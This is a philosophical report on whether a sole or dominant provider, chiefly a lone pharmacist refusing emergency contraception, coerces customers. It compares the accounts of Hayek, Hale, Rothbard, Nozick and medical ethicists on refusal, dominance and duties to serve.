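# Refusals by dominant providers and whether declining to serve can coerce

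## What is in dispute when a dominant provider refuses

Conscientious refusal means declining to supply a lawful good or service in the belief that supplying it would be wrong. People called up to fight have long claimed a right to it. The practice spread in medicine when countries legalised abortion. Britain's Abortion Act of 1967 allowed anyone with a conscientious objection to decline to take part, except where treatment was necessary to save the woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury. In 1973 the US Congress passed the Church Amendment, which protected people and institutions that refused to perform abortions or sterilisations. Professionals now object to many other practices, from contraception to sedating dying patients into unconsciousness, as the bioethicist Mark Wicclair recounts in *Conscientious Objection in Medicine*.

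When a provider refuses, the customer or patient can usually go to someone else, and the refusal means only an extra errand. The dispute arises when there is no one else to go to. This report tests the common view that an integrity-based refusal is harmless when alternatives exist but coercive when the refuser is the sole or dominant provider. A refusal is integrity-based when the refuser declines because taking part would be wrong, rather than because the act would be bad for the person asking. A provider is dominant when the people it serves cannot replace it without an unreasonable burden.

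Both halves of the claim have critics. The first half is that a refusal is harmless when another provider is available, and the law professor Robert Vischer (2006) comes close to it in *Conscience in Context*. He argues that a woman whose pharmacist will not sell her the morning-after pill may protest or organise a boycott, but that legislators have no reason to step in so long as another pharmacy will supply her. The philosopher Carolyn McLeod (2010) argues in *Harm or Mere Inconvenience?* that the refusal harms her even when the other pharmacy is close by. Much of the dispute is about the word "harm". Elizabeth Fenton and Loren Lomasky, whom McLeod is answering, hold that the pharmacist merely fails to provide a benefit, which harms the woman only if she was entitled to the drug from that pharmacist. McLeod counts any real setback to a person's interests as harm, and she accepts that her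 case will not persuade readers who use the narrower sense. "Harmless" is therefore probably too strong, but her objection does not rule out the weaker claim that, with another pharmacy nearby, the refusal may set back the woman's interests without wronging her.

Several writers think a lone provider should sometimes have to serve, but they don't call its refusal coercive. Fenton and Lomasky argue from licensing that a pharmacist should have to dispense a drug that is hard to get elsewhere. Cantor and Baum (2004), in *The Limits of Conscientious Objection*, reach a similar conclusion from a professional's duty to patients. If they are right, the lone provider can have a duty to serve whether or not refusing coerces anyone.

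### One pharmacy, and the next one 50 miles away

In a hypothetical town with one pharmacy, its owner, a pharmacist, will not dispense emergency contraception because he believes doing so would be wrong. A woman comes in the morning after a condom has broken. Nobody else in town sells the drug, and the next pharmacy is 50 miles away. The distance comes from *Conscientious Refusal*, in which the ethicist Margaret McLean imagined a pharmacist with no competitor within 50 miles. Cantor and Baum contrasted a poor rural teenager who has only one pharmacy nearby with the "savvy urbanite" who drives to another one. When they wrote, most American buyers still needed a prescription. Levonorgestrel, the drug in this example, has since become available over the counter in the United States, but that does not help a woman whose only pharmacy does not stock it.

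Levonorgestrel delays ovulation and does nothing once ovulation has happened. Taylor, Kapp and Steiner (2024) used that fact in *Maximizing the effectiveness of 1.5 mg levonorgestrel for emergency contraception* to calculate the most the drug could achieve after a given delay. Sex can lead to pregnancy only in the six days that end with the day of ovulation. The chance of conception on those days, in order, is about 4, 13, 8, 29, 27 and 8 per cent, which adds up to 89 points of risk. A woman who takes the pill straight after sex is too late only if she is on the last day, which carries 8 of the 89 points, so the pill can remove at most 91 per cent of the risk. If she waits a day, the pill is too late for sex on either of the last two days, which together carry 35 points, and the maximum drops to 61 per cent. It is 28 per cent after two days and 19 per cent after three.

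On these figures, waiting a day raises the chance of pregnancy from about 1 in 75 to about 1 in 17 for a woman who had sex during that six-day window. The true chances may be lower, since the daily figures come from couples who were trying to conceive, but the ratio between them would be the same.

The 50 miles matter mainly because travelling them delays taking the drug, which becomes less effective with time. A woman with a car and a free afternoon is delayed by a couple of hours and loses little of the drug's effect, while a teenager who has to wait until the next day for a lift loses about a third of the effect.

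A pharmacist in a city refuses, because of his beliefs, to sell a woman a pill, and she gets it within ten minutes from another pharmacy round the corner. That pharmacy then closes on a Friday evening, leaving his as the only one within 50 miles. If a refusal is coercive when the customer has nowhere else to go, his refusal was harmless on Friday morning and is coercive on Monday, though his beliefs and conduct haven't changed. Anyone who accepts this claim has to explain how coercion can depend on whether a competitor stays open.

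### What makes a provider dominant

Few providers are the only one. Even the town's pharmacist has a rival a long drive away. Dominance therefore has to depend on how hard it is to go elsewhere, and people can trade one kind of difficulty for another. A courier would spare the woman the journey but add a fee and perhaps a night's delay. A clinic in the town might quickly fit a copper intrauterine device, which the *U.S. Selected Practice Recommendations for Contraceptive Use, 2024* describe as highly effective for emergency contraception and allow up to five days after sex, but this means a medical procedure and a device she may not want. The distant pharmacy might stock ulipristal, a different pill that works about as well as levonorgestrel for the first three days after sex and better on the fourth and fifth, so the farther shop could be the better one for a woman who can't travel until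 then.

A provider can therefore be dominant for some people and some goods but not for others. The pharmacist is dominant for the teenager without a car but not for her neighbour who has one. He may not be dominant for ordinary birth-control pills even if he refuses to sell them, since a woman can get several months' supply in one trip elsewhere. Prescription medicines have fewer possible sellers. Wicclair points out in *Conscientious Objection in Health Care* that American states grant pharmacies a monopoly on dispensing them, so a grocer cannot supply them.

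The usual tests of how much burden a refusal may impose rely on the word "reasonable". Cantor and Baum want rural objectors to refer customers to a pharmacy "within a reasonable radius", and where no referral is practical they think the pharmacist may have to dispense. Vischer would have the state make sure that people can fill every valid prescription within a reasonably defined area. The ethicist Dan Brock, according to an account from Harvard Medical School, allows refusal if the professional tells the patient about the option and refers her to a willing colleague, and if the referral puts no "unreasonable burden" on her. McLean instead uses a sliding scale, on which the duty to treat grows as the alternatives become fewer. This suits levonorgestrel, which becomes less effective with delay, better than any fixed radius would. But the scale applies to duties, and it is less obvious that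 coercion comes in such fine degrees.

Several providers can also be dominant together. If all six pharmacies in a city refuse, the woman is no better off than in the town, even though each pharmacy can truthfully say that it is one of six. This can happen without any agreement between the pharmacies, as long as they act alike.

### Four ways to refuse

A pharmacist who says "I don't dispense that" and asks for nothing is making a flat refusal. A conditional refusal sets terms, such as "I will dispense it if you talk to my pastor first." A standing refusal is a policy announced in advance. Cantor and Baum want every pharmacy that does not stock the drug to post a prominent sign that begins "We do not provide emergency contraception" and names a source of help. Such a sign spares people a wasted trip and a humiliating conversation, and it gives them time to get the drug elsewhere before they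 need it. It also changes what people do, because some who see it will never ask at the counter. A standing refusal can also carry a condition. If the shop announced that it would serve nobody who bought emergency contraception elsewhere, everyone in town who needs insulin would be under pressure not to buy emergency contraception.

In the fourth case, the pharmacist refuses to serve a customer and also keeps other suppliers away. He might hold on to the customer's paper prescription, or buy the empty shop across the street so that no competitor can open there. The philosopher David Zimmerman described a similar case, in which an employer offers a destitute islander a pittance to live on while preventing anyone from building a boat to leave. Zimmerman called the offer coercive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* suggests that any coercion lies in preventing the boat-building.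 Similarly, the pharmacist would have to justify buying the shop even if he did not have to justify his refusal.

Professional ethics already draws roughly this line. Cantor and Baum allow a right to object but no right to obstruct, and the North Carolina Board of Pharmacy has a similar policy. McLean calls the two "stepping away" and "stepping in between". Referral is harder to classify, since some objectors think that sending the woman to a willing colleague makes them accomplices, and Wicclair would give their view of complicity considerable weight. In the town, a woman with a telephone can find the next pharmacy herself, so the pharmacist's silence about it may do her little harm. If he keeps her prescription, though, he has taken something she already had.

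Of the four, the flat refusal is the hardest to count as coercion, because it demands nothing. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* describes coercion as a technique for getting others "to do or not do something". Kiener, in the reference entry *Coercion*, defines it as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. Robert Nozick's 1969 analysis set the terms for most later work. Roughly, the coercer wants to keep someone from an action and announces a consequence that would make it less attractive, and the other person believes the announcement and holds back, partly to avoid that consequence. The pastor case roughly fits this analysis, since the woman can give in by going to see him, whereas a flat refusal would leave her nothing to give in to. Whether the pastor's terms amount to a threat or an offer depends on the baseline, the situation they are compared with.

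One might answer that the refusal does stop her from taking the pill. But it does so by leaving her without the means, which is different from locking her in a room or frightening her out of a choice she could otherwise make. The answer is stronger if the pharmacist intends to keep her from getting the drug at all. Wicclair calls an objection "inner-directed" when the objector wants to avoid taking part in wrongdoing himself, and "outer-directed" when he wants to prevent other people from acting wrongly, which Wicclair counts as obstruction. A pharmacist may say the same thing to the customer in either case. An outer-directed pharmacist in the city fails because the woman can go to another pharmacy nearby, but in the town he may succeed in keeping the drug from her.

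### Refusing for one's own sake and refusing for the customer's

An integrity-based refusal also differs from a paternalistic one, in which the refuser acts for the other person's good. Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, imagines Rob, who hides his own car keys so that his friend Fatima cannot drive to a concert that may damage her hearing. Fatima has no claim to the car, but Groll thinks Rob still wrongs her, because competent adults have a right to be the only ones who act purely for the sake of their own good. A pharmacist who withheld the pill because he thought the woman would regret taking it would be in Rob's position. The pharmacist in the town, by contrast, is concerned with his own part in the act, and would refuse even if he were certain that the pill would make her life better.

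Wicclair's *Conscientious Objection in Healthcare and Moral Integrity* (2016) ties integrity to the convictions that make a person who they are. Wicclair compares two intensive-care doctors. One thinks that life support for an 89-year-old with advanced Alzheimer's disease is an unjust use of scarce resources, but he routinely tolerates injustices of that kind, so providing life support would not compromise his integrity. The other believes that sedating a patient into unconsciousness amounts to unjustified killing, and she would risk dismissal rather than offer it. Forcing her to offer it would cause her guilt, a sense of self-betrayal and a loss of self-respect. That gives her a claim to an exemption, which the patient's health and other interests can still override.

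The burden on her is real even if her conviction is false. Many pharmacists who object to emergency contraception believe that it can destroy an embryo, and they are mistaken if levonorgestrel works only before ovulation. Wicclair argues that protecting only people who are right about morality and the facts would end accommodation. The argument is more convincing for moral beliefs than for beliefs about ovulation, which evidence can correct, and Cantor and Baum consider refusals based on medical misunderstanding unacceptable. The pharmacist in the town should therefore be someone who objects to contraception itself, since no fact about the drug would change his mind.

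### Four positions

There are four views of what a pharmacist does to a woman when he refuses to sell her a pill. The first is that he coerces her, because he withholds something indispensable that she cannot get elsewhere. The second is that refusing to deal never coerces, however badly the other person needs the deal. The third is that the refusal can coerce her only if he owes her the service. The fourth is that the wrong is her dependence on his will, which exists even when he sells her the pill.

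## The view that withholding something indispensable is coercion

In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), the economist Friedrich Hayek generally defended free markets, but he thought a monopolist could sometimes coerce. He defined coercion as controlling another person's circumstances so that, to avoid a greater evil, that person has to give up his own plans and serve the controller's ends. On this account, coercion requires a threat of harm and the intention to use that threat to bring about certain conduct. So someone who borrows a library book that another reader wanted upsets her plans but does not coerce her.

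### The spring and the portrait

Hayek thought that the terms on which people offer their services hardly ever coerce. He imagined wanting a portrait by a famous artist who will not paint for less than a very high fee. He wrote that it would be absurd to call this coercion, and he held the same of anything else a person can do without. The artist's refusal is conditional, since he would paint for a high enough fee. Murray Rothbard, quoting the passage in an essay on Mises Daily, inserted "or at all?" after the fee, which would make it a flat refusal.

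Hayek's contrasting case is a spring in an oasis. Settlers come there expecting to buy water at a reasonable price. Then perhaps a second spring dries up, and they can survive only by doing whatever the owner of the remaining one demands. Hayek called this a clear case of coercion.

Water differs from a portrait in being indispensable, or in Hayek's words "crucial to my existence or the preservation of what I most value". *Hayek's Conception of Freedom*, an article in the journal Reason Papers, points out that he needed this condition to keep ordinary market disappointments from counting as coercion. But the second half of the phrase could cover even a portrait, if someone valued social standing above everything and needed the portrait for it. Hamowy, in *Hamowy's Critique of Hayek's Concept of Freedom*, used an attachment to social prestige to argue that the definition counts voluntary contracts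 as coercion. Hayek could reply with what he wrote later in the chapter, that the coercion that matters is the kind likely to affect "the normal, average person", since most people can do without a portrait. An unwanted pregnancy can disrupt almost anyone's health, work and family for years, so emergency contraception probably counts as indispensable by this test, although a woman can usually survive without it.

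The owner of the spring also has no competitor. Hayek held that an employer cannot coerce if he can take away only one job among many, but that the manager in a mining town may exercise "an entirely arbitrary and capricious tyranny". The pharmacist in the one-pharmacy town likewise has no competitor for the teenager who cannot get a lift to another one.

Finally, the owner of the spring makes demands, and the settlers serve his ends by meeting them.

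### A refusal that asks for nothing

A pharmacist who refuses to serve a woman on any terms may control the only supply of something indispensable, but he demands nothing from her, so she has no way of serving his ends. Hayek wrote that if the act that causes a person's predicament is not meant to make her do or not do specific things, it affects her freedom no differently than a fire or a flood would. By this test, the refusal is a misfortune that leaves the woman as free as she was before.

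Suppose the owner of the oasis fences off the spring and will not sell water to anyone at any price, so the settlers must leave or die. He has treated them worse than an owner who demands obedience for each bucket, yet on Hayek's definition he has coerced nobody. A defender of the definition can accept this, since a murderer need not coerce his victim either. Hayek himself said that forcing someone's hand to trace a signature is not coercion, because the victim has not acted, but is just as bad. If that is right, showing that a flat refusal is not coercive does little to excuse it.

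Some flat refusals come closer to his definition. A pharmacist might announce that he will never sell emergency contraception, hoping that the town's young people will stop having sex. He would be using the prospect of harm to change what they do, though he asks for no payment and may never meet most of them. A pharmacist who refuses only to avoid taking part in what he regards as wrongdoing has no such aim. American labour law also distinguishes refusals by their purpose. In *Bargaining, Duress, and Economic Liberty*, the legal theorist Robert Hale (1943) explained that the National Labor Relations Act left employers free to turn workers away for ordinary reasons but penalised them for doing so to interfere with union membership.

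Hayek's account also has trouble with its own central case, the owner of the spring. Hayek denied that a man is coerced when the threat of starvation drives him to take a distasteful, badly paid job from the only employer who will have him. The employer did not cause the man's poverty, but the owner of the spring did not dry up the other spring either, and the pharmacist did not make his competitors close. So the account needs another way to distinguish the owner of the spring from the employer.

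*Hayek's Response to Hamowy's Critique*, which Liberty Fund reprinted in 1981, makes explicit that a coercer must put the other person in a position she regards as worse than the one she would have been in without his action. By this test, a seller who adds to her options does not coerce her, however high his price. This seems to clear the owner of the spring as well, since water at a ruinous price is better than no water. Hayek still held that the owner could coerce, arguing that people regard such services as "rights to be counted upon", so that refusing them "except on unusual terms" makes their situation worse. He also thought that the only doctor available to perform an urgent life-saving operation should have a moral and legal obligation to operate, even on a patient who could not pay.

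That obligation would bind a doctor who flatly refused, but Hayek still used the word "coercion" only for refusing except on unusual terms. The reply also fits badly with his argument in the book that a definition of coercion cannot take people's rights for granted, because rights are among the arrangements that prevent coercion. And under the reply, the woman in the town must show not only that she needs the pill and has nowhere else to go, but also that she is entitled to count on the pharmacy for it.

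Hayek's remedy also suits monopolists who make demands. Where a monopolist might acquire coercive power, he thought the best safeguard was probably to make him treat all customers alike, charging everyone the same prices and not discriminating. This would stop the owner of the spring from charging each family as much as it could bear, and a pharmacist from selling the pill only to married women. But a pharmacist who sells it to nobody already treats everyone alike. Making him sell it would require a duty to serve, like the one the law places on common carriers.

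Hayek did recognize that sellers with strong convictions about their customers' purposes might be a problem. He wrote that buyers are independent of sellers because sellers trade for their own advantage and normally care little what happens to the goods. "We should be very dependent on the beliefs of our fellows" if they sold only when they approved of our ends. Someone who refuses to sell for reasons of integrity is a seller of that kind, and whether the teenager in the town gets the pill depends on his beliefs, even if he is not coercing her.

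### Hale and the law behind the counter

Hale took a much broader view of coercion in an earlier article, *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923). He was reviewing a book by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who wanted the government to prevent private compulsion but otherwise mostly leave the economy alone. Hale replied that private compulsion is inherent in property.

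Hale argued that owning something means having the government keep everyone else away from it, including people who would use it peacefully. The owner can lift that ban for anyone he likes, so other people do what he wants in order to get it lifted. This is why a customer pays five cents for a bag of peanuts and a worker with no money takes a job. No law forbids the worker to eat, but some owner controls each piece of food, and unless he can grow his own he has to obey an employer to get any. Customers and workers can also put pressure on owners by withholding their cash and labour. Hale concluded that a person's income is the price others pay him for not using his power to withhold.

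The pressure depends on the alternatives. An employer's threat to withhold wages works, Hale wrote, "in proportion to the difficulty" of finding another employer who will pay them. If all the peanut buyer's alternatives were worse than losing five cents, the owner could charge her more. One could likewise measure the pharmacist's power by the most a woman would give up to get the pill from him. By that measure, he has little power over anyone in the city and a good deal over the teenager in the town. The measure also explains how he can gain coercive power within a weekend when a competitor closes.

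The owners in Hale's main examples want money or labour, and the pharmacist wants neither. The argument can still apply to his outright refusal if the pill is on the shelf. A woman who left the full price on the counter and took the packet would be breaking the law, even though she had used no force. On this view, the pharmacist does more than decline to help, because his refusal to sell keeps in place a legal prohibition that he could lift with no burden except on his conscience.

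The argument is weaker if the shopkeeper never ordered the drug, because the law is then not protecting any stock and he is withholding his own effort. Hale described workers' power to withhold their labour as one that the law neither creates nor destroys. The law would still matter if the drug required a prescription, because it would then stop other shops from selling it.

Courts have sometimes stopped owners from excluding people who had nowhere else to go. Hale discussed a 1908 Vermont case in which the court held that a dock-owner had acted unlawfully by unmooring someone else's vessel in a storm. Two years later, a Minnesota court made the owners of a ship pay $500 for the damage it did while tied to another man's dock through a storm, but suggested that the dock-owner could not lawfully have cast the ship adrift. He received compensation for his dock but nothing for the bargaining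 power the storm had given him. The court reasoned that the emergency had suspended the ordinary rules of property, so it did not need to find coercion. However, the dock-owner only had to tolerate a ship, whereas a duty to dispense would make the pharmacist carry out the sale himself, which is what he objects to doing.

### What Hale's argument loses

If withholding something another person needs is coercion, a man who keeps both his kidneys coerces a patient dying for lack of one. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski raises this objection in *Are Markets Coercive?* (2026), a post introducing his article of the same name in the journal Politics, Philosophy and Economics. The law protects a person's body at least as firmly as it protects his property, so Hale's reasoning seems to apply to both. Hayek makes a similar complaint in a footnote in *The Constitution of Liberty*. He quotes a reviewer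 who thought that a seller coerces buyers simply by setting a price, then cites Hale's 1923 article in connection with the "abuse" of the word "coercion".

Hale could have accepted the kidney example, because he denied that calling an act coercive condemns it. He argued that if "coercion" means pressure that a person has no right to apply, then condemning the pressure for being coercive is circular. He therefore preferred to use the word without moral judgement. This is consistent, but it gives up most of what people use the word for. As Hale observed, the public demands a special justification for conduct it calls coercive, but not for other conduct. Someone who accuses the lone pharmacist of coercion is usually trying to make him justify himself, and the accusation no longer does so if the grocer next door coerces his customers too.

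Hale's argument does not automatically favour the customer. He wrote that taking control of a factory from its owner and giving it to officials or a union would transfer the power to constrain without changing the amount of constraint. Similarly, a law that made the pharmacist dispense the pill would relieve the woman by constraining him. Hale thought that which arrangement left people with more power to do what they wanted depended on the facts of each case.

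Zwolinski agrees with Hale that property, backed by state power, restricts people's options, and that this is coercion in a real, descriptive sense. To make the word useful again, he asks how much the coercion matters, which depends on whether people have alternatives, whether vital interests are at stake and how widely power is dispersed. Company towns do badly by these criteria, while a competitive market with a decent safety net usually does well. Zwolinski thinks this defends markets better than the claim that voluntary exchange is never coercive, since that claim cannot explain why competition is better than monopoly.

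The refusal in the city hardly matters on these criteria, while the refusal in the town matters a great deal to the teenager. But the kidney example is still a difficulty. If only one living person is a match for a dying patient, the patient has no alternative, his life is at stake and one person holds all the power. By all three criteria, refusing the kidney would be at least as serious as anything that happens in a company town. Yet most people think the potential donor may refuse, because it is his body. The objecting pharmacist claims a similar, if smaller, stake in his own integrity. These criteria measure only the position of the person refused, so they cannot establish whether that stake is large enough to justify refusing.

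### Hayek and Hale on the one-pharmacy town

If the town's pharmacist would sell the pill to the teenager only after she had talked to his pastor, Hale would call that coercion, and Hayek probably would too. If a pharmacist in the city set the same condition, Hayek would find no coercion and Hale would find a little. They disagree most about the town pharmacist's outright refusal to sell. On Hayek's definition it is not coercion, because the pharmacist is not trying to make her do anything. On Hale's account, the pharmacist is using his legal power to keep the pill from her, and that power is greater because she has so few alternatives.

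The common view that a flat refusal is harmless in the city and coercive in the town depends on both Hayek's threshold, under which coercion begins only when the provider controls something indispensable, and Hale's willingness to find coercion where nobody has made a demand. The two do not combine easily. Property law bars the woman from taking the packet in the city just as it does in the town, so Hale's reason for calling the refusal coercive applies in both places. Hayek's threshold marks the point at which a person is no longer in a position to reject a monopolist's demands, but a flat refusal contains no demand to reject. Neither argument shows why withholding should become coercion when the alternatives run out. Hayek's only explanation, in his reply to Hamowy, was that people have a right to count on the service.

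## The view that declining to deal never coerces

Hayek appealed to a right to count on the service only after Ronald Hamowy criticized his definition of coercion. In a 1961 critique, Hamowy, a libertarian, objected that the definition condemned voluntary bargains. Murray Rothbard later drew on the critique to argue that declining to deal with someone is never coercion, however badly that person needs the deal.

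### The host and the dinner jacket

Hayek was certain that a hostess who invites only people who meet her standards of dress coerces nobody. Hamowy added a guest who cares a great deal about his social standing and will lose it if he misses the party. His dinner jacket is at the cleaners, a tailor would need at least a week to make another, and the party is on Saturday. The hostess is now setting a condition for something the guest most values, which seems to be coercion on Hayek's wording. Hamowy then changed the condition, so that she would invite the guest if he agreed to wash all the silver and china. That looks like an ordinary, if eccentric, bargain, but Hayek's wording makes it coercive for this guest.

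A host who sent the same invitation to someone who doesn't care about parties would not be coercing him. So whether the host coerces depends on the guest's state of mind, which the host may know nothing about.

Hamowy also asked what Hayek meant by a "reasonable price" for water in the oasis. If Hayek meant a competitive price, nobody can work it out when there is only one seller. Hamowy asked whether coercion begins at one dollar a gallon, at ten or at a thousand, and whether an owner who asks only for the settlers' friendship is coercing them.

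His last example is the closest to the pharmacist. The owner of the spring won't sell its water at any price because he believes the spring is sacred to his gods and that offering the water to anyone would be sacrilege. Under Hayek's definition, he does not coerce anyone, because he makes no demands. Rothbard concluded that the definition of coercion should be narrow enough to also exclude an owner who charges a ruinous price, though one could instead conclude that it should be wide enough to include the owner of the sacred spring.

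### Whether Hayek's reply works

Hayek spelled out in his reply that coercion must leave the victim worse off. By that test the host does not coerce the guest, because an invitation adds to the guest's options even if he has to wash the dishes. Hamowy answered in a later article, which Rothbard quotes, that the guest is worse off than before the host decided to have a party at all. This is true, but Hayek also required that the coercer intend to bring about the victim's conduct, and the host did not arrange the party to get his dishes washed. The exchange does show that the worse-off test gives different results depending on which earlier situation one picks for comparison.

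The reply partly answers the charge that coercion has become subjective. Wanting something badly no longer makes the other person's terms coercive. In the oasis example, where Hayek still wanted to find coercion, he relied on what people generally regard as a right, which depends less on one person's tastes. He also replaced the standard of a reasonable price with "unusual terms", so the settlers can compare the owner's demands with what he charged before the other spring dried up, without knowing what a competitor would have charged.

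That comparison is impossible for an operation that a surgeon has just invented. Expecting something also doesn't give someone a right to it. The Reason Papers article *Hayek's Conception of Freedom, Coercion, and the Rule of Law* (1980) points out that the settlers' assumption about the price was not a contract, and concludes that the owner owes them nothing. Hayek offered no argument that the owner owes them anything. He cited David Hume's view that the case for property lapses in a besieged city, but that is a reason to share out goods in an emergency. It doesn't settle whether the person who withheld them was coercing anyone.

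### Refusal as half of the freedom to exchange

Rothbard defined coercion as physical violence, or the threat of it, against someone's person or justly held property. In *F.A. Hayek and the Concept of Coercion*, a chapter of his book *The Ethics of Liberty*, he argued that the freedom to make an exchange implies an equal freedom not to make it. On this view, the owner of the spring is responsible only for his own actions and property, and he did not poison the other springs or create the desert.

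Rothbard rejected Hayek's claim that a mining-town manager's power was arbitrary. He argued that no reason for refusing to deal is more arbitrary than another, because people in business pursue many satisfactions besides money. On this view, a pharmacist who refuses to stock a product out of religious conviction needs no more justification than one who refuses because it doesn't sell, and no official has to decide whose convictions are serious enough.

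Rothbard also imagined an epidemic in a community whose only physician refuses to treat anybody or leaves town. In Rothbard's view, others may criticise the physician morally, but he has coerced no one. If they force him to treat them, they enslave him, and only they are using coercion. The economist Walter Block agrees in *Hayek's Road to Serfdom* (1996), and asks whether the law could stop the physician from taking a holiday. Block adds in a footnote that even someone who could free every slave by pressing a button, and declines to, coerces nobody.

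Most people would think badly of the man who left the button alone. The position allows this, because it concerns what people may use force to prevent, and they may condemn many acts that they may not forcibly prevent. Nozick also held in his later work that society may enforce only a layer of negative rights, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*. A libertarian can therefore think that the town's pharmacist behaves badly and still oppose making him dispense.

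This view gives a simple answer in the case of the pharmacist whose competitor closes on a Friday evening. His conduct is the same on Monday, so he is no more coercive than before. He can also tell whether he is coercing someone without knowing how far she would have to travel to reach another pharmacy. The teenager is now much worse off, but on this view that is her misfortune and not something he has done to her.

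### Rothbard's claim that there is no middle ground

*Power and Coercion*, part of Rothbard's book *Power and Market*, describes a case in which A refuses to make an exchange with B, and B pulls out a gun and orders him to make it. Rothbard argued that either B is committing violence and someone should stop him, or B is justifiably resisting A's "economic power", with no middle ground. Anyone who thinks that refusing is coercive has to side with B, he argued, and must then use force against every refusal, including a worker's refusal to work.

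A person can consistently believe that the owner of the spring coerces the settlers and that the portrait painter coerces nobody. Hamowy's questions about the price of water show that such a line is hard to draw, which is some reason for caution, but there can still be clear cases on either side. Calling a refusal coercive also doesn't commit anyone to answering it with force. Hayek thought that a nagging spouse could coerce, but that outlawing nagging would be worse. A town could respond to the pharmacist's refusal by paying a second pharmacist to open. Rothbard would object to the taxes, but nobody would have forced the first pharmacist to do anything.

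Rothbard's description of B also has a problem. His definition protects only *just* property, so whether B's force is aggression or defence depends on who justly owns the thing B is demanding. He took this seriously. Mises Review's *Private Property's Philosopher* (1999) explains that he would have taken land from present owners, in Latin America and elsewhere, if claimants could prove that someone had seized it from them or their ancestors.

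Anyone who claims that a provider's refusal coerces nobody first has to show that he was entitled to refuse. Wysocki (2020), in *Problems With the Notion of Freedom and Voluntariness in Right Libertarianism*, sets out a version of this objection that he takes from the philosophers G. A. Cohen and Serena Olsaretti. If only a violation of rights can make someone unfree, then a market that respects rights contains no unfreedom by definition, and its defenders cannot cite the absence of unfreedom as a reason for having it. Similarly, "he is within his rights, so he isn't coercing her" doesn't support the claim that he is within his rights. The libertarian case needs a theory of what people can own, and Nozick and Rothbard disagree about what that theory should be.

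### The only waterhole in the desert

In *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) attached a condition to ownership, a proviso he adapted from John Locke. Someone who takes an unowned thing gets a permanent right to it only if he does not thereby worsen the position of people who can no longer use it, or if he compensates them. So nobody may claim the only waterhole in a desert and charge what he likes. The proviso also limits later owners, an effect Nozick called its "historical shadow". A person may not buy up all the drinkable water if he could not originally have claimed it all. And if every other waterhole dries up, the owner of the last one may no longer charge what he likes, even though the drought is not his fault. Nozick thought the case would be different if the owner's waterhole had survived because he took special precautions.

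For Nozick, the owner's right never extended to keeping desperate travellers from the last water, so their thirst does not override it. An overridden right would leave a moral trace, such as a reason to make it up to the owner, and here there is none. An owner who keeps them from the water claims more than he owns, and no one has to show that he threatened them or wanted anything from them.

The proviso can therefore deal with the sacred spring, which Hayek's definition does not cover. An owner who sells to nobody leaves the settlers at least as badly off as one who overcharges them. In Nozick's own example, the owner of the only island in the area may not order a castaway off as a trespasser, and that owner asks for nothing either. If such an owner posted an armed guard, a libertarian could call the guard's force coercive because it would no longer defend anything the owner was entitled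 to, but the refusal itself would still be only a mistake about how much he owns.

The proviso also covers owners who act alike without an agreement, since Nozick applied it to what owners do "in coordination with others or independently of them". The Reason Papers article describes a case in which three spring owners, without colluding, all charge more than the settlers can pay. It argues that if the three are together coercing the settlers, then any industry that sells essential products is coercing the people who cannot afford them. Nozick can avoid this result, because his test is whether the settlers are worse off than they would be if nobody had taken the springs.

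Most industries and most people who provide a service pass that test. Nozick described a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals and refuses to sell it except on his own terms. The researcher has deprived nobody of anything, because others can get the same chemicals. Neither someone who bought his entire supply nor the only surgeon who can perform a certain operation would violate the proviso. A person who finds a curative substance in a remote place and takes all of it is an intermediate case. At first he makes nobody worse off, since no one else would have found it. But as time passes, it becomes more likely that someone else would have, so Nozick thought the finder's right might weaken. He defended time limits on patents for a similar reason.

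The town's pharmacist resembles the researcher more than the owner of the waterhole. His pills come from a factory, and the woman would be no closer to getting one if he had never opened a shop. She might answer that a small town can support only one pharmacy, so his shop keeps out another that would have served her. Her complaint is reasonable, but Nozick's proviso concerns people who lose the use of something anyone was free to take, and a town's business is not obviously like that. Nozick also set the baseline at life without private appropriation, which is so low that he expected only catastrophes to fall below it.

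The Mises Institute's *Robert Nozick and Murray Rothbard* notes that Rothbard rejected the proviso. He instead limited ownership to land a person has put to use, so the first shipwrecked sailor to reach an empty island cannot claim all of it and charge the others for coming ashore. That limit does not help settlers whose only water comes from a well that its owner dug and maintains.

### Monopolies that the state protects

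Rothbard defended the owner of the spring partly on the ground that he had not poisoned the others. That defence is weaker for a seller whose competitors the law keeps out. In a 1958 memo, reprinted in the Mises Institute's *Rothbard Graduate Seminar 2026 Supplementary Readings* (2026), Rothbard praised the economist Lawrence Abbott for arguing that competition fails only where something restrains the market, and that a small number of sellers does not in itself prevent competition. By this standard, a pharmacist whose rival has retired has done nothing wrong. Neither have six pharmacies that agree to refuse, since Rothbard regretted that Abbott counted voluntary cartels as restraints. But he would object to a law that stops a grocer from dispensing prescription drugs. He called guilds and cartels that co-operate with the state "private governments", a label that fits a pharmacist who lobbied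 for the law better than one who only works under it.

The libertarian remedy is to repeal the law and let the pharmacist go on refusing. Mises Institute's *The Problem with Public Goods and So-Called Economic Power* gives the general reasoning in a defence of Rothbard on employment, arguing that if the background to an offer is unjust, the objection is to the injustice and not to the offer. This position is consistent, but it does little for a woman who needs a prescription filled before the legislature next meets. While the law stands, the pharmacist cannot fairly claim that she would be no better off without both him and his legal protection, because the grocer might then have served her. Some writers go further and argue that a licensed provider gives up the right to refuse.

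### Opening a well and making someone work

Rothbard treated the spring and the physician alike, but his argument about slavery applies only to the physician. A law letting the settlers draw their own water would require the owner to stand aside, whereas a law making the physician treat patients would require him to work under threat of punishment. Rothbard's theory of contract depends on the same difference. He held that people can give away their property but not their will, so a court may enforce a transfer of goods but may not make someone perform a service merely because he promised to. If a promise cannot justify compelled work, another person's need is unlikely to justify it.

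The Reason Papers article uses Hayek's definition of coercion against his view that the only doctor able to perform a life-saving operation should have to do so. Such a law would meet all the conditions for coercing the doctor, because he would serve the patient's ends, face a threat from the state, lose the liberty to practise as he sees fit, and be the one person the order targets. Hayek could admit this, since he accepted that preventing coercion means coercing people, and he thought general rules, announced beforehand, did the least harm. Hamowy had already objected that a law enslaving every male citizen for two years would be perfectly general. Hayek also wanted government to coerce only to prevent coercion, violence and the like. If a doctor who refuses outright is not coercing anyone, it is hard to see how that principle permits forcing him to operate.

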